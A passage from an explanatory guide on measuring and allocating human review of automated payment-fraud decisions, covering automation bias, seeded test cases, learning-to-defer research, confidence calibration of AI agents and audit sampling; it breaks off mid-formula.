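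Yet the students with the aid responded correctly to more events overall, 89 of 100 against 84, because its help on ordinary events outweighed the extra errors it caused. A firm that looked only at overall accuracy would miss those extra errors, which matter most if the system's rare failures are also its most expensive. Warning reviewers about the bias is unlikely to remove it. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded from a review of the research that the bias affects experts as well as novices and that neither training nor instructions prevent it.

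Loss of vigilance is a decline in detection over time. In 1948, N. H. Mackworth reported that people watching for occasional brief signals detected fewer of them after the first half hour. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) says Mackworth also found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, while urging people to pay attention had no effect. Researchers still disagree about whether tired watchers become worse at recognising a signal, become more reluctant to report one, or stop looking.

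Rarity causes people to miss things even when they are fresh and can look for as long as they like. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe showed this in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013). Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a working hospital. Even with these additions, only about 1% of cases were cancers. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in one sitting, knowing that it was a study, and missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven were not too faint to see.

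The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers, but the result fits many laboratory studies. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were no worse at telling them from other items, but they needed more evidence before reporting one. The researchers found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the published average may be too high.

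### What carries over to payment review

None of these experiments involved payment analysts. The nearest match is probably the network security analysts described in *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance*, who investigate alerts one at a time and find that most are false.

Rarity should affect reviewers much less in the invented processor's alert queue than in a mammography clinic, because about 15% of the alerts are fraud. Among passed payments, though, fraud is rarer than the targets in almost all of the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined. A reviewer who does well on alerts could therefore do badly on random checks of passed payments, so the processor should measure performance on the two tasks separately.

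How many errors reviewers catch also depends on their working conditions. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simulator while an automated system watched for malfunctions. When the system's reliability stayed constant, they became markedly worse at noticing its failures after about 20 minutes, but they noticed failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task. A developer who approves commands while writing software is also dividing attention between tasks. A payment analyst whose whole job is to review alerts is closer to the monitoring-only condition, which is one reason to expect a better result than 13.6%.

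Payments are also harder to review than commands. Someone who knows the language can recognize a dangerous command by reading it, but a payment from a stolen account may look exactly like one from its owner, however carefully a reviewer studies the record. In Bartolucci and Vivo's formula, these cases belong to p∞, the part of the error that checking never removes.

The direction of automation bias is also hard to predict. A reviewer who defers to the system's flag will refuse too many honest customers, but the same reviewer has learned that most alerts are false and may release payments too readily. A processor can find out which error is more common only by testing its own reviewers.

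### Plant known errors in the queue

The basic method is the one Evans and colleagues used and suggested hospitals could adopt for routine audits. The processor takes payments it has confirmed as fraud, changes the names and account details, and adds them to the queue as ordinary alerts. The software must prevent these seeded payments from moving money or triggering contact with a customer. Reviewers should know that the programme exists, but not which alerts are seeded.

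The catch rate is the share of seeded frauds that the reviewers refuse. Its margin of error, at the usual 95% level, is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where *p* is the catch rate and *n* is the number of seeded frauds. With 200 seeded frauds and a true catch rate of 80%, the margin is about 5.5 percentage points either way. Halving it would take 800.

Two hundred seeded frauds are enough to measure a whole team's catch rate but not an individual reviewer's. A reviewer who gets 20 of them and has a true catch rate of 80% could easily score anything from about 63% to 97%. Estimates for each kind of fraud are also less precise. If 50 of the 200 are account takeovers, the margin of error for takeovers alone is about 11 percentage points. Catch rates in the coding study ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the fault, so a processor that seeds only obvious frauds will overestimate its reviewers'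 catch rate.

The seeded frauds should also be about as common as real ones. Adding 200 to a day's queue of 58,950 alerts would hardly change it, but a special test session in which half the payments were fraudulent would probably overstate the catch rate, as the second mammogram test did. Spreading the seeded frauds across the shift would show whether reviewers catch fewer as the day goes on. The processor could also attach a misleading "low risk" note to half the seeded frauds. If reviewers catch 80% of the frauds with a normal note and 60% of those with a misleading one, the 20-point gap measures their automation bias.

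A catch rate needs a second figure beside it, because a reviewer who refuses everything catches every fraud. So the processor should seed payments that it knows to be good and record how many the reviewers wrongly refuse. The standard way to combine the two figures comes from signal detection theory, which Caruso and colleagues also used:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of frauds refused, F is the share of good payments refused, and *z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means the reviewer is better at telling fraud from good payments. Suppose one reviewer refuses 80% of frauds and 10% of good payments, while another refuses 60% of frauds and 3% of good payments. Both have a d′ of about 2.1. The second reviewer recognises fraud about as well but requires more evidence before refusing, so clearer instructions on when to refuse would probably help more than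 training in spotting fraud.

Airports train and monitor security screeners in a similar way. The screening machine adds a fictitious gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real bag and notifies screeners immediately when they find it (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*). In the United States, screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take remedial training.

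The planted items may also improve detection. In the researchers' own experiments, students searching for a rare letter among similar ones found more of the real targets when the experimenters planted extra targets and pointed them out afterwards. The benefit depended on the planted letter matching the real one, so planting stolen-card purchases might do little to help a reviewer spot a fake invoice. The benefit also may not appear at work. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserted cases did not improve detection over having two people screen. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to help people find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also produced more false alarms.

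The feedback that reviewers receive also matters. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift towards answering "nothing there" in studies that gave feedback after every item. When almost every item is harmless, such feedback mostly confirms that the reviewer was right to pass it. The processor can avoid that problem by giving feedback only on the seeded frauds. Becker and colleagues think their students improved because targets seemed more common, rather than because of the feedback. If seeding does raise the catch rate, the processor has to keep doing it, because the measured rate applies only to a queue with seeded frauds in it.

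### Review some alerts twice

Seeded frauds are based on past cases, so they may not reflect criminals' current methods. To cover current cases, the processor can send a sample of real alerts to a second reviewer who does not see the first verdict. The verdict is hidden because people may abandon a correct judgment when they see a wrong answer, as the heart-sound trial showed.

The results also give a rough catch rate. Suppose two people each review the same 1,000 alerts, and later investigation confirms which of the payments they refused were fraud. The first reviewer caught 120 frauds and the second caught 125, including 100 that the first also caught. The first reviewer therefore caught 100 of the 125 frauds that the second found, or 80%. If the two miss frauds independently, there were 120 × 125 ÷ 100 = 150 frauds in all, including five that neither reviewer caught.

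The calculation assumes that the two reviewers' errors are independent, so it overstates the catch rate when both tend to miss the same frauds. If another 30 frauds looked so ordinary that neither reviewer would ever refuse them, the calculation would still give 80%, although the first reviewer had caught only 120 of 180, or 67%. The estimate is therefore best read as an upper limit. Simple agreement between reviewers is even less reliable as a measure, because two people who release every transaction always agree.

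The processor should also record how long each review takes and how often reviewers override the system by releasing a flagged payment. Neither figure measures accuracy, but both are easy to collect for every alert and can show a change between seeded tests. If the typical check drops from five minutes to one, reviewers have probably stopped doing part of it. The processor can also estimate what override rate to expect. Reviewers who refuse 80% of the flagged frauds and 10% of the flagged good payments would refuse about 21% of alerts and release 79%, so a release rate of 97% would be a clear warning. A rate near 79% would be only weak reassurance, because reviewers who refused 21% of alerts at random would produce the same rate and catch only 21% of the flagged fraud.

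### What an 80% catch rate costs the processor

If reviewers confirm 80% of the 9,000 flagged frauds, they stop 7,200 of the day's 10,000, or 72%. The other 2,800 go through because the model never flagged 1,000 of them and reviewers released 1,800. Since the 80% is estimated from 200 seeded frauds, the true share stopped could be from about 67% to 77%.

Refusing every flagged payment automatically would stop 90% of fraud. Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight: people and system together should do better than the system alone, or at least no worse than people alone. The processor's reviewers fail the first standard when measured by fraud stopped, because the processor employs them mainly to release honest customers' payments. If they wrongly refuse 10% of the good payments in the queue, they release the other 44,955 each day.

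At $200 each, the 1,800 frauds released by mistake each day cost $360,000, or about $8 for each honest payment rescued. Reviewers' pay adds about $4, so each rescue costs about $12, three times the figure in the staffing calculation, which was based on perfect reviewers. Raising the catch rate by one percentage point stops 90 more frauds a day and saves $18,000. Reviewing 200 seeded frauds takes one reviewer less than three working days and costs the processor about $670.

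## Choose which transactions go to a person

Across its whole queue, the invented processor spends an average of about $12 for each honest payment its reviewers rescue. Some reviews bring in far more than they cost and others lose money, so the processor can save money by choosing which payments its reviewers see.

### When a review pays for itself

Suppose the processor would otherwise let a payment through. Let *p* be the chance that the payment is fraudulent and L the loss if it is. Reviewers catch a share *c* of the frauds they see, so a review prevents an expected loss of pcL. It costs *r* in the reviewer's time. Reviewers also wrongly refuse a share *e* of good payments, and each of those refusals costs *m* in lost fees, complaints and departing customers. Review pays when

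pcL > r + (1 − p)em

or, solved for the risk,

p > (r + em)/(cL + em)

Suppose *r* is $4, made up of about $3.20 in pay per alert, from the staffing calculation, plus an allowance for software and supervision. Suppose also that reviewers catch 70% of frauds (*c*) and wrongly refuse 5% of good payments (*e*). They are about as skilled as the earlier team, which caught 80% and wrongly refused 10%, but less inclined to refuse payments. If *m* is $20, a $500 payment merits review above a risk of about 1.4%, and a $20 payment only above about 33%. A processor that used one risk threshold for every payment would waste time on small payments or fail to review large ones that merit it.

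The processor can also refuse a payment automatically. Compared with that, a review gains (1 − p)(1 − e)m by releasing good payments, but costs *r* plus p(1 − c)L for the frauds that the reviewer releases by mistake. Refusing without review is therefore cheaper when

p > ((1 − e)m − r)/((1 − c)L + (1 − e)m)

Together, the two formulas give a range of risk in which a person is worth the money:

| Payment | Approve automatically | Send to a reviewer | Refuse automatically |
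|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | below 33% | 33% to 60% | above 60% |
| $200 | below 3.5% | 3.5% to 19% | above 19% |
| $500 | below 1.4% | 1.4% to 8.9% | above 8.9% |

These ranges depend on *m*, which is probably the hardest figure to estimate. With *m* fixed at $20, the processor would automatically refuse a $5,000 payment at a risk of only 1%. But a business whose $5,000 payment fails may take its account elsewhere. If *m* were $200 for that payment, the review range would run from 0.4% to 11%.

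The range disappears if reviewers are inaccurate enough. For a $500 payment, reviewers who catch less than about 26% of frauds are never the cheapest choice, whatever the risk. The testers who caught 13.6% of dangerous commands would fall well below that threshold. A processor therefore needs measured values of *c* and *e* before it can use the rule. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), a paper on auditing AI outputs, similarly argues that if nobody knows how reliable the human checkers are, one human verdict per output generally can't establish how accurate the system is.

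An instant payment leaves no time for review, so it has no middle range. The processor has to approve or refuse it, and refusing is cheaper when the risk exceeds m/(L + m), which is about 3.8% for a $500 payment.

### Rank by net benefit when staff are short

The cost rule can recommend more reviews than the team has time for. The processor should then start with the reviews that gain most over the better of the two automatic decisions. With the same reviewers and costs, five payments compare like this:

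| Payment | Risk | Net gain from review |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 1% | $8.81 |
| $60 | 25% | $5.75 |
| $500 | 3% | $5.53 |
| $20 | 50% | $2.50 |
| $500 | 30% | −$35.70 |

If the team has time for three reviews, it should review the top three payments, for a total gain of about $20. A queue sorted by risk would put the $20 payment first and the payment with a 30% risk second. Reviewing the three riskiest payments would lose about $27, mainly because reviewers would sometimes release a $500 payment that the system should refuse. If some reviews take longer than others, the processor should rank payments by gain per minute of review.

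When every reviewer is busy, reviewing one case means giving up the gain from reviewing another. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026) prove a general version of this in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*: the best policy gives each case to the person or model with the highest expected performance after subtracting a "shadow price" for their limited time. If a firm has one model and one review team, the team should get the cases where its advantage over the model is largest, even if it would do better than the model on every case.

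If the most valuable review that the processor has to skip would have gained $9 before counting the reviewer's time, the cost rule should use $9 instead of $4. This raises the threshold for a $500 payment from 1.4% to about 2.8%. The processor can also use the $9 figure to decide whether to add reviewers, because as long as that figure stays above $4, another reviewer would more than cover their cost.

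Payments arrive throughout the day, so the processor can't rank them all before reviewers start. Wu and colleagues' algorithm raises the price whenever a person or model has received more than its planned share of cases, and lowers it otherwise. During a busy hour, only the payments most worth reviewing would reach a person. Their experiments measured correct answers rather than money, so a payment firm would have to add its own costs.

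### Learning to defer

The cost rule uses one catch rate for every payment, but reviewers recognise some frauds more easily than others. Someone who knows a company's suppliers may spot a fake invoice at once but have no way to recognise a stolen card. *Learning to defer* methods train a model on past decisions to choose which cases to hand to a person and, in some versions, which person. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed this as an extension of rejection learning, in which a model declines to decide the cases it is least sure about.

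Under rejection learning, a model might hand over a case it has a 60% chance of getting right, even if the reviewer has only a 55% chance. It might also keep a case it has a 95% chance of getting right, even if the reviewer has a 99% chance. Learning to defer reverses both choices because it compares the two chances.

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes a standard way to train such a system. The developer adds "defer" to the model's possible answers, alongside "fraud" and "good". For each past case, the training data include the true outcome and the reviewer's decision. Training rewards the model for scoring the true answer highly and, where the reviewer was right, for scoring "defer" highly too. The model then defers new cases like those reviewers usually get right.

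Without a workload limit, this method could send every case to the best reviewer. Alves, Sampaio and colleagues worked on this problem in *FiFAR* (2023), a collaboration between the fraud detection software company Feedzai and researchers in Lisbon. They combined a million synthetic bank account applications with the decisions of 50 simulated analysts, each of whom could handle only a limited number of cases in a batch. Some analysts relied heavily on the model's score, some considered only a few details, and some were more likely to wrongly reject older customers.

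The researchers compared three methods across 300 scenarios. The simplest refused the riskiest 5% of applications, assigned the next riskiest to analysts at random until the analysts reached capacity, and accepted the rest. The other two also predicted each analyst's errors and used the predictions to decide who got which case. Errors were scored by counting one missed fraud as about 19 wrongly refused applicants, so lower scores were better. The model alone scored 918. With a mixed team, the simplest method scored between 746 and 768, and the other two scored between 765 and 790.

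The researchers suspect that the training data contained too few frauds to predict the analysts' errors well. The better of the two elaborate methods did perform best when all the analysts on the team were of one type with simple habits. A firm with an ordinary mixed team might therefore do better starting with the simple method.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a later method from the group that had better results. DeCCaF learns from one analyst's decision per case, which is often all a firm has. It weights errors by their cost, then looks for the best way to divide a whole batch of cases among analysts within each one's workload limit. In tests with teams of nine simulated analysts, it cut the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%.

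That figure measures how much a firm gains by distributing work well among reviewers who are already worth having. It does not show that human review was worth paying for, because the researchers designed the analysts to do better, on average, than refusing every alert, and gave the model only about a tenth of the cases. Like FiFAR, the test used account applications rather than payments, and no real analysts took part.

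### Learning to defer since 2024

Feedzai (2025) announced in May 2025 that it had released the FiFAR data and OpenL2D, a tool for creating simulated analysts. The accompanying paper appeared in the journal Scientific Data. The release makes methods easier to compare, but a firm still has to find out whether its own analysts behave like the simulated ones.

*When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model's own predictions can get much worse when it also has to learn which of several expert reviewers to trust, and proposes a training method to prevent this. Collecting the training data is also expensive, because many methods need every expert's answer to every case. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) reduces this cost by asking only some of the experts about each case.

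Other researchers have dropped the assumption that a reviewer's accuracy stays the same. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models reviewers' fatigue, and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) allows experts' skill and availability to change. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose accuracy on healthy patients fell from about 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Their system tracks whether an expert's recent answers were right and sends that expert fewer cases when accuracy drops. It made more accurate decisions than a version that ignored time, though again with simulated experts.

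The system can measure a reviewer's accuracy only on the cases it sends them, so if it stops sending cases to a tired reviewer, it can't detect when they have recovered. Payment firms also can't rely on disputes to detect that a reviewer is tired this afternoon, because a dispute may arrive three weeks later. Seeded frauds give immediate results, but 200 a day among 819 reviewers is about one per reviewer every four days, which is too few to detect a bad afternoon.

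### Why equally accurate systems need different amounts of review

All of these methods need a score that separates cases the system will get right from those it will get wrong. Overall accuracy does not measure how well a score does this. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI data company Scale AI, tested 16 AI agents on 750 audits of hospital records. In one audit, an agent had to decide whether a patient had developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each agent gave a verdict and a confidence from 0% to 100%, and verdicts below a chosen confidence would go to a clinician.

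The reliability of the agent and clinicians together is

R = ka + (1 − k)h

where *k* is the share of cases the agent keeps, *a* is its accuracy on those cases, and *h* is the share of the remaining cases that clinicians get right. The researchers chose each agent's threshold on half the cases and tested it on the other half. An agent qualified if the lower end of the margin of error for R was at least 76%.

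On the first half of the cases, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was 72.8% accurate and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 was 72.5%. To qualify, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to clinicians, but Sonnet 5 had to send only 29.6%. Sonnet 5's confidence better separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones. When a right verdict was compared with a wrong one, the right one had the higher confidence about 68% of the time for Sonnet 5 and 60% for GPT-5.4, compared with 50% by chance. As a result, Sonnet 5 was right on about 84% of the cases it kept and GPT-5.4 on about 78%.

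Both met the same target, but their estimated reliability differed, at 85.6% for Sonnet 5 and 82.8% for GPT-5.4. Review rates at a single target can also mislead. Two other agents, Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3, were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was a better guide to whether it was correct, yet Qwen needed a review rate of 61.9% and MiniMax only 33.9%. Qwen's available thresholds were so far apart that the one it used gave much higher reliability than the target required.

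Chatrath and colleagues assumed that people would get 90% of these cases right, but no clinicians reviewed them. That assumption is optimistic because most catch rates that researchers have measured are lower. Chatrath and colleagues also calculated the lowest human success rate at which each agent would still qualify, which was 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4. A buyer comparing the two should test its reviewers against those figures, since a team that got 75% right would be good enough for Sonnet 5 but not for GPT-5.4.

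### When scores are overconfident

A score is *calibrated* if, for example, 1% of the payments that score 1% are fraudulent. If 3% of them are actually fraudulent, the cost rule would let a $500 payment with that score through, although a review would have gained about $5.50. The processor can check calibration by grouping old payments by score and comparing each group's score with its actual fraud rate. If the scores rank payments in the right order, the processor can correct the numbers without replacing the model.

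A correction can't help when most cases have the same score. In the hospital audits, Google's Gemini models gave 100% confidence on up to 73% of cases. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five different values, and the only threshold that met the target sent every case to a clinician. A fraud model trained on millions of payments usually produces more finely graded scores than an agent asked how confident it is, so firms should be especially careful about using an agent's stated confidence to decide which transactions people review.

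### When offenders stay below the threshold

The cost rule sends large payments to review at lower risks than small ones, which gives criminals a reason to split them. At a risk of 2%, a $500 payment goes to a reviewer but five $100 payments do not, because the threshold for $100 is about 7%. The processor can reduce this problem by adding up linked payments, such as those from one account to one payee in a day, and applying the rule to the total. Criminals may then spread the payments over several accounts, so the processor also has to link payments that share a device or payee.

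People adjust to published limits even when they are doing nothing illegal. Naito cites research showing that after the European Patent Office introduced fees for excess claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. Scores that combine several features are harder to game, but Naito expects AI tools to learn to satisfy all of them eventually. Keeping the thresholds secret helps only until offenders work them out by trial and error. Random checks help because offenders can't avoid them by choosing a particular amount.

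### When nobody learns whether a refused payment was good

If the processor approves a fraudulent payment, the cardholder will usually dispute it. If it refuses a good one, the customer may complain or just use another card. The processor therefore learns much more about its wrong approvals than about its wrong refusals.

If the reviewers who catch 70% of fraud check all 58,950 daily alerts, they refuse 6,300 frauds and about 2,500 good payments. If the processor records every refusal as fraud, 28% of those records are wrong. The other 2,700 frauds go through and come back as disputes. The processor would calculate from these records that its reviewers catch 77% of fraud, when they actually catch 70%. A model retrained on the same records would learn to flag more customers like those wrongly refused, and reviewers might then refuse them too.

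*Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) makes a related criticism of learning to defer. The method can require true outcomes that do not depend on the human decision, and a firm often has none. Seeded good payments help the processor estimate its reviewers' errors, but they do not show how many of the real payments it refused were good.

The processor could find out by releasing a random 1% of refused payments, about 88 a day, and waiting for disputes. Each released payment would represent 100 refused ones. But about 63 of the 88 would be fraudulent, and they would cost about $12,600 a day, which the processor should cover itself. Testing only small payments would reduce the cost, but the processor would learn nothing about large ones.

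Phoning the customers behind 88 randomly chosen refusals would take little more than one reviewer's working day. This would be less reliable than releasing the payments, because a criminal who has taken over an account may have changed the phone number and would then confirm the payment. A sensible compromise would be to phone most of the sample using older contact details, and release only a few small payments to check the answers.

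### Should people be allowed to submit less?

Better selection can't keep review adequate forever if the number of cases that need a person keeps growing faster than the staff. Naito proposes slowing that growth by limiting what people may submit. Halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time until reviewers are overloaded. The preprint server arXiv adopted a simple limit of this kind in 2026, allowing each person two submissions a month.

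Naito's proposal, Flow-by-Flow, combines a limit for each verified person with a score based on things a computer can count, such as pages and claims. It also caps the hours that reviewers work. Someone who exceeds the limit or the allowed score can still submit, but has to spend time on each extra submission. Naito's example is a supervised wait, with a base of two hours and up to 16 hours for a very complex submission. Naito rejects a fee because one high enough to deter a rich company would exclude many other people. Naito offers the wait only to show that such a system is possible and doesn't recommend adopting it.

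In a simulation of 100,000 sets of assumed conditions, the load typically exceeded capacity in year eight under the full proposal and in year five with more reviewers alone. This advantage depends on how long the score keeps working. If applicants learn to get around it within about six years, the proposal does better than extra reviewers in fewer than half of the simulated cases, and Naito concedes that applicants might need only one or two years. The limit on the number of submissions is more robust, but applicants can respond by making each submission longer.

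Waiting would also be hardest for people who are disabled or live far from an office, while a company can pay someone to wait. It would not deter valuable submissions either. If waiting costs $30 an hour, an applicant who expects to gain $10,000 from a filing of twice the permitted complexity would still submit it unless the base wait exceeded 166 hours. The cap protects reviewers from overload, but excess submissions must wait or be turned away. In a typical simulation, they make up half of all demand by year ten. Such limits may not survive legally. The US patent office adopted a limit on claims in 2007 and withdrew it in 2009 after being challenged in court.

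A processor that earns a fee on each payment has little reason to limit how many payments customers make. Limits make more sense for disputes, because a customer with an AI tool can write many plausible claims in minutes. A limit of three open disputes per customer would slow down someone filing false claims in bulk. But if a thief used a customer's card ten times, the limit would also keep the customer from disputing all ten payments at once, unless the processor counted them as one dispute.

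## Check a sample of the transactions nobody reviews

Nobody looks at 9.94 million of the invented processor's payments each day, however well it chooses the ones its reviewers see. About 1,000 of those unreviewed payments are fraudulent in the example. A real processor would not know that number, but it could estimate it by having people check an audit sample of them.

### Why a small sample can measure a huge stream

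Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, has the same problem. Its contractors process more than 1.1 billion claims a year, and people review only a small number of them, according to *Medicare payment operations and their role in identifying improper payments* (2026), a report by MedPAC, which advises Congress on Medicare. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, measures the errors using a random sample of about 37,500 claims a year, roughly one in 30,000. For 2025 it estimated that 6.55% of the money went on improper payments. CMS's *Improper Payment Rates and Additional Data* gives a 95% interval of 5.9% to 7.2%.

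The sample can be this small because its precision depends almost entirely on how many items people check. The margin of error used earlier for seeded frauds, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), includes the sample size *n* but not the total number of items, N. Strictly, the margin should also be multiplied by √(1 − n/N). For Medicare, that changes it by about 0.002%, so the same sample would be about as precise if Medicare handled ten times as many claims.

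This works only if people check a random sample. If staff chose claims that looked easy to verify, or took all 37,500 from one hospital, the formula would no longer apply.

### The rule of three

Suppose the processor checks 3,000 randomly chosen passed payments and finds no fraud. If a share *p* of passed payments is fraudulent, the chance that *n* independent checks find none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample is the one that would produce such a sample only 5% of the time:

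(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is called the *rule of three*. If a firm checks *n* transactions and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n.

For the processor, the upper limit is 3/3,000, or 0.1%, so its clean sample is consistent with up to about 10,000 missed frauds a day. At the true rate of about 0.01%, roughly three in four such samples would contain no fraud. The checks would take 42 reviewers a day and cost about $10,000.

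In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues applied the rule to reports of keyhole surgery in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 for a larger study or 12 in 100 for a smaller one. They called it premature, or even irresponsible, to recommend an operation based on one such study.

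The 3/n figure is a ceiling and a poor estimate of the actual rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such upper bounds to be "conservative" can backfire in later decisions. If the processor checked 3,000 transactions for its old fraud model and 300 for a new one, and found no missed fraud in either sample, the new model's ceiling would be ten times as high. A manager who compared the two ceilings would keep the old model only because more of its transactions had been checked.

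### What a random sample misses

Customers over 85 might make up 0.5% of the processor's customers. If they pay as often as everyone else, a sample of 3,000 payments would contain about 15 of theirs. Suppose criminals target these customers so heavily that half of all the missed fraud is against them. About 1% of their payments would then be fraudulent, 100 times the overall rate, but there would still be an 86% chance that the sample contained none of those fraudulent payments.

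Medicare's auditors had this difficulty too. From 1996 to 2002 they sampled about 6,000 claims a year, which gave a national rate but, according to CMS, was too few to give rates for each contractor or type of service. The larger sample shows that rates can vary widely around the national figure. CMS's *Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT)* reports an overall rate of 6.55% for 2025, with 24.12% for medical equipment and 3.15% for hospital inpatient claims.

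A random sample will also probably miss a single ruinous transaction. If one $5 million payment goes to a criminal, the chance that it is among the 3,000 transactions checked that day is about one in 3,300.

### Sample some groups more heavily

The remedy is *stratified sampling*, in which a firm divides transactions into groups and draws a separate random sample from each. It can check a larger share of transactions in groups that are small, risky or expensive to get wrong, and even check every payment above $1 million. To estimate the total number of errors, it multiplies each group's error rate by the number of transactions in that group and adds the results.

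Suppose that over a month the processor checks 1,000 payments by customers over 85 and 20,000 by everyone else:

| Group | Payments passed a day | Checked | Frauds found | Estimated frauds a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 85 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 500 |
| Everyone else | 9,890,000 | 20,000 | 1 | 495 |
| Total | 9,940,000 | 21,000 | 11 | 995 |

Without the reweighting, 11 frauds in 21,000 checks would suggest about 5,200 frauds a day, more than five times the reweighted estimate. The figure for older customers is precise enough to act on, with a 95% interval of about 240 to 910 frauds a day. The other figure is based on a single fraud, and finding one more would have added 495 to it. Heavy sampling of a small group therefore improves the estimate for that group, but does little to improve the estimate of the overall total unless the group contains most of the errors.

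Estimating a rate for all transactions requires checking at least some from every group, so U.S. Bank could not have calculated one by reweighting its below-threshold tests. Medicare's targeted audits have the same limitation. MedPAC describes contractors who look for particular billing errors and keep a share of what they recover. In 2024 they identified $227.8 million in savings, less than 1% of the improper payments estimated from the random sample that year. Nobody could have worked out the total from the audits alone.

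### How many checks it takes to notice a change

A firm may care less about the exact error rate than about whether it is rising. Suppose 0.1% of payments go out with a wrong amount, and the processor wants to know if that doubles to 0.2%. The usual formula for the number of checks in each of two periods is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real doubling. With rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, the answer is about 23,500 checks in each period, or about $78,000 of reviewers' time.

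Rarer errors need more checks. Noticing a rise in missed fraud from 0.01% to 0.02% would take about 235,000 checks in each period, which would occupy the processor's whole review team for four days. Large changes need far fewer. If the rate of wrong amounts jumped from 0.1% to 1%, about 1,060 checks in each period would be enough. Sampling is therefore a good way to find out that a system has broken, but it takes many more checks to show that the system has become slightly worse.

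### Control charts

A processor that samples every day and compares each day with the one before at 5% significance would get a false alarm about every 20 days. Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories devised the *control chart* for this problem in the 1920s and later explained the reasoning behind it in *Statistical Method from the Viewpoint of Quality Control*. The chart plots a measurement over time between limits, usually three standard deviations above and below the normal level. Staff investigate when a point falls outside the limits and otherwise leave the process alone, because some variation is always due to chance.

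With 3,000 checks a day and a normal error rate of 0.1%, the processor expects three errors a day. The standard deviation is about √3, or 1.7, so the upper limit is 8.2 and a day with nine or more errors calls for an investigation. Chance alone would produce such a day about once every 260 days. If the error rate doubled, it would take six or seven days on average for a day to exceed the limit.

Three errors a day is near the minimum for such a chart. The processor would find a missed fraud in its 3,000 checks only about once every three days, so it would have to plot monthly totals. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) offers newer tests for machine-learning systems. A firm can apply them continuously without raising the false alarm rate, and they ignore changes in the data that do not make the model's results significantly worse. For example,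 a seasonal rise in holiday bookings need not set off an alarm if the fraud model handles it well.

### Acceptance sampling

When transactions arrive in batches that can wait, a firm can use another method from factories, *acceptance sampling*, which means checking a sample to decide whether to release the whole batch. Dodge and Romig's *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929) used probability theory to keep defective lots from the buyer at the lowest inspection cost. According to *What is Acceptance Sampling?* by NIST, the US standards agency, the US military first applied the method to bullets in the Second World War, because testing every bullet would have left none to ship.

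Suppose a company sends the processor a payroll file of 20,000 payments the day before payday. The processor checks 300 at random and releases the file only if all 300 are correct. It would release a file with errors in 1% of its payments about 5% of the time. But it would hold a file with errors in only 0.1% about 26% of the time, and someone would then have to check the rest. If the processor allowed one error in the 300, it would release 96% of files with the 0.1% error rate, but also about 20% of those with the 1% rate.

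NIST stresses that the method is for deciding whether to accept a batch, not for estimating its quality. It also quotes Dodge, whose wider aim was to inspect more when quality is poor and less when it is good, which gives producers a reason to improve. Medicare is trying something similar with home health agencies in six states. MedPAC says an agency starts by having all its claims reviewed, either before it submits them or after payment. If it follows the rules for six months, it can move to spot checks of 5% of its claims. A processor could treat the companies that send it payroll files the same way.

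### Combine many model judgments with a few human ones

A second model can judge every transaction at a much lower cost than human reviewers. But it may be consistently too harsh or too lenient, so a firm can't just count its verdicts. *Prediction-powered inference* uses a small random sample of human verdicts to correct for this bias. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed the method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for scientists who have many machine predictions but few measurements, extending an older technique from survey sampling.

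Suppose AI agents settle the processor's 1,000 disputes a day, and the processor wants to know how many they settle wrongly. Over a month, people decide 500 randomly chosen disputes afresh, and a judge model decides all 30,000. The estimated error rate is

h + λ(M − m)

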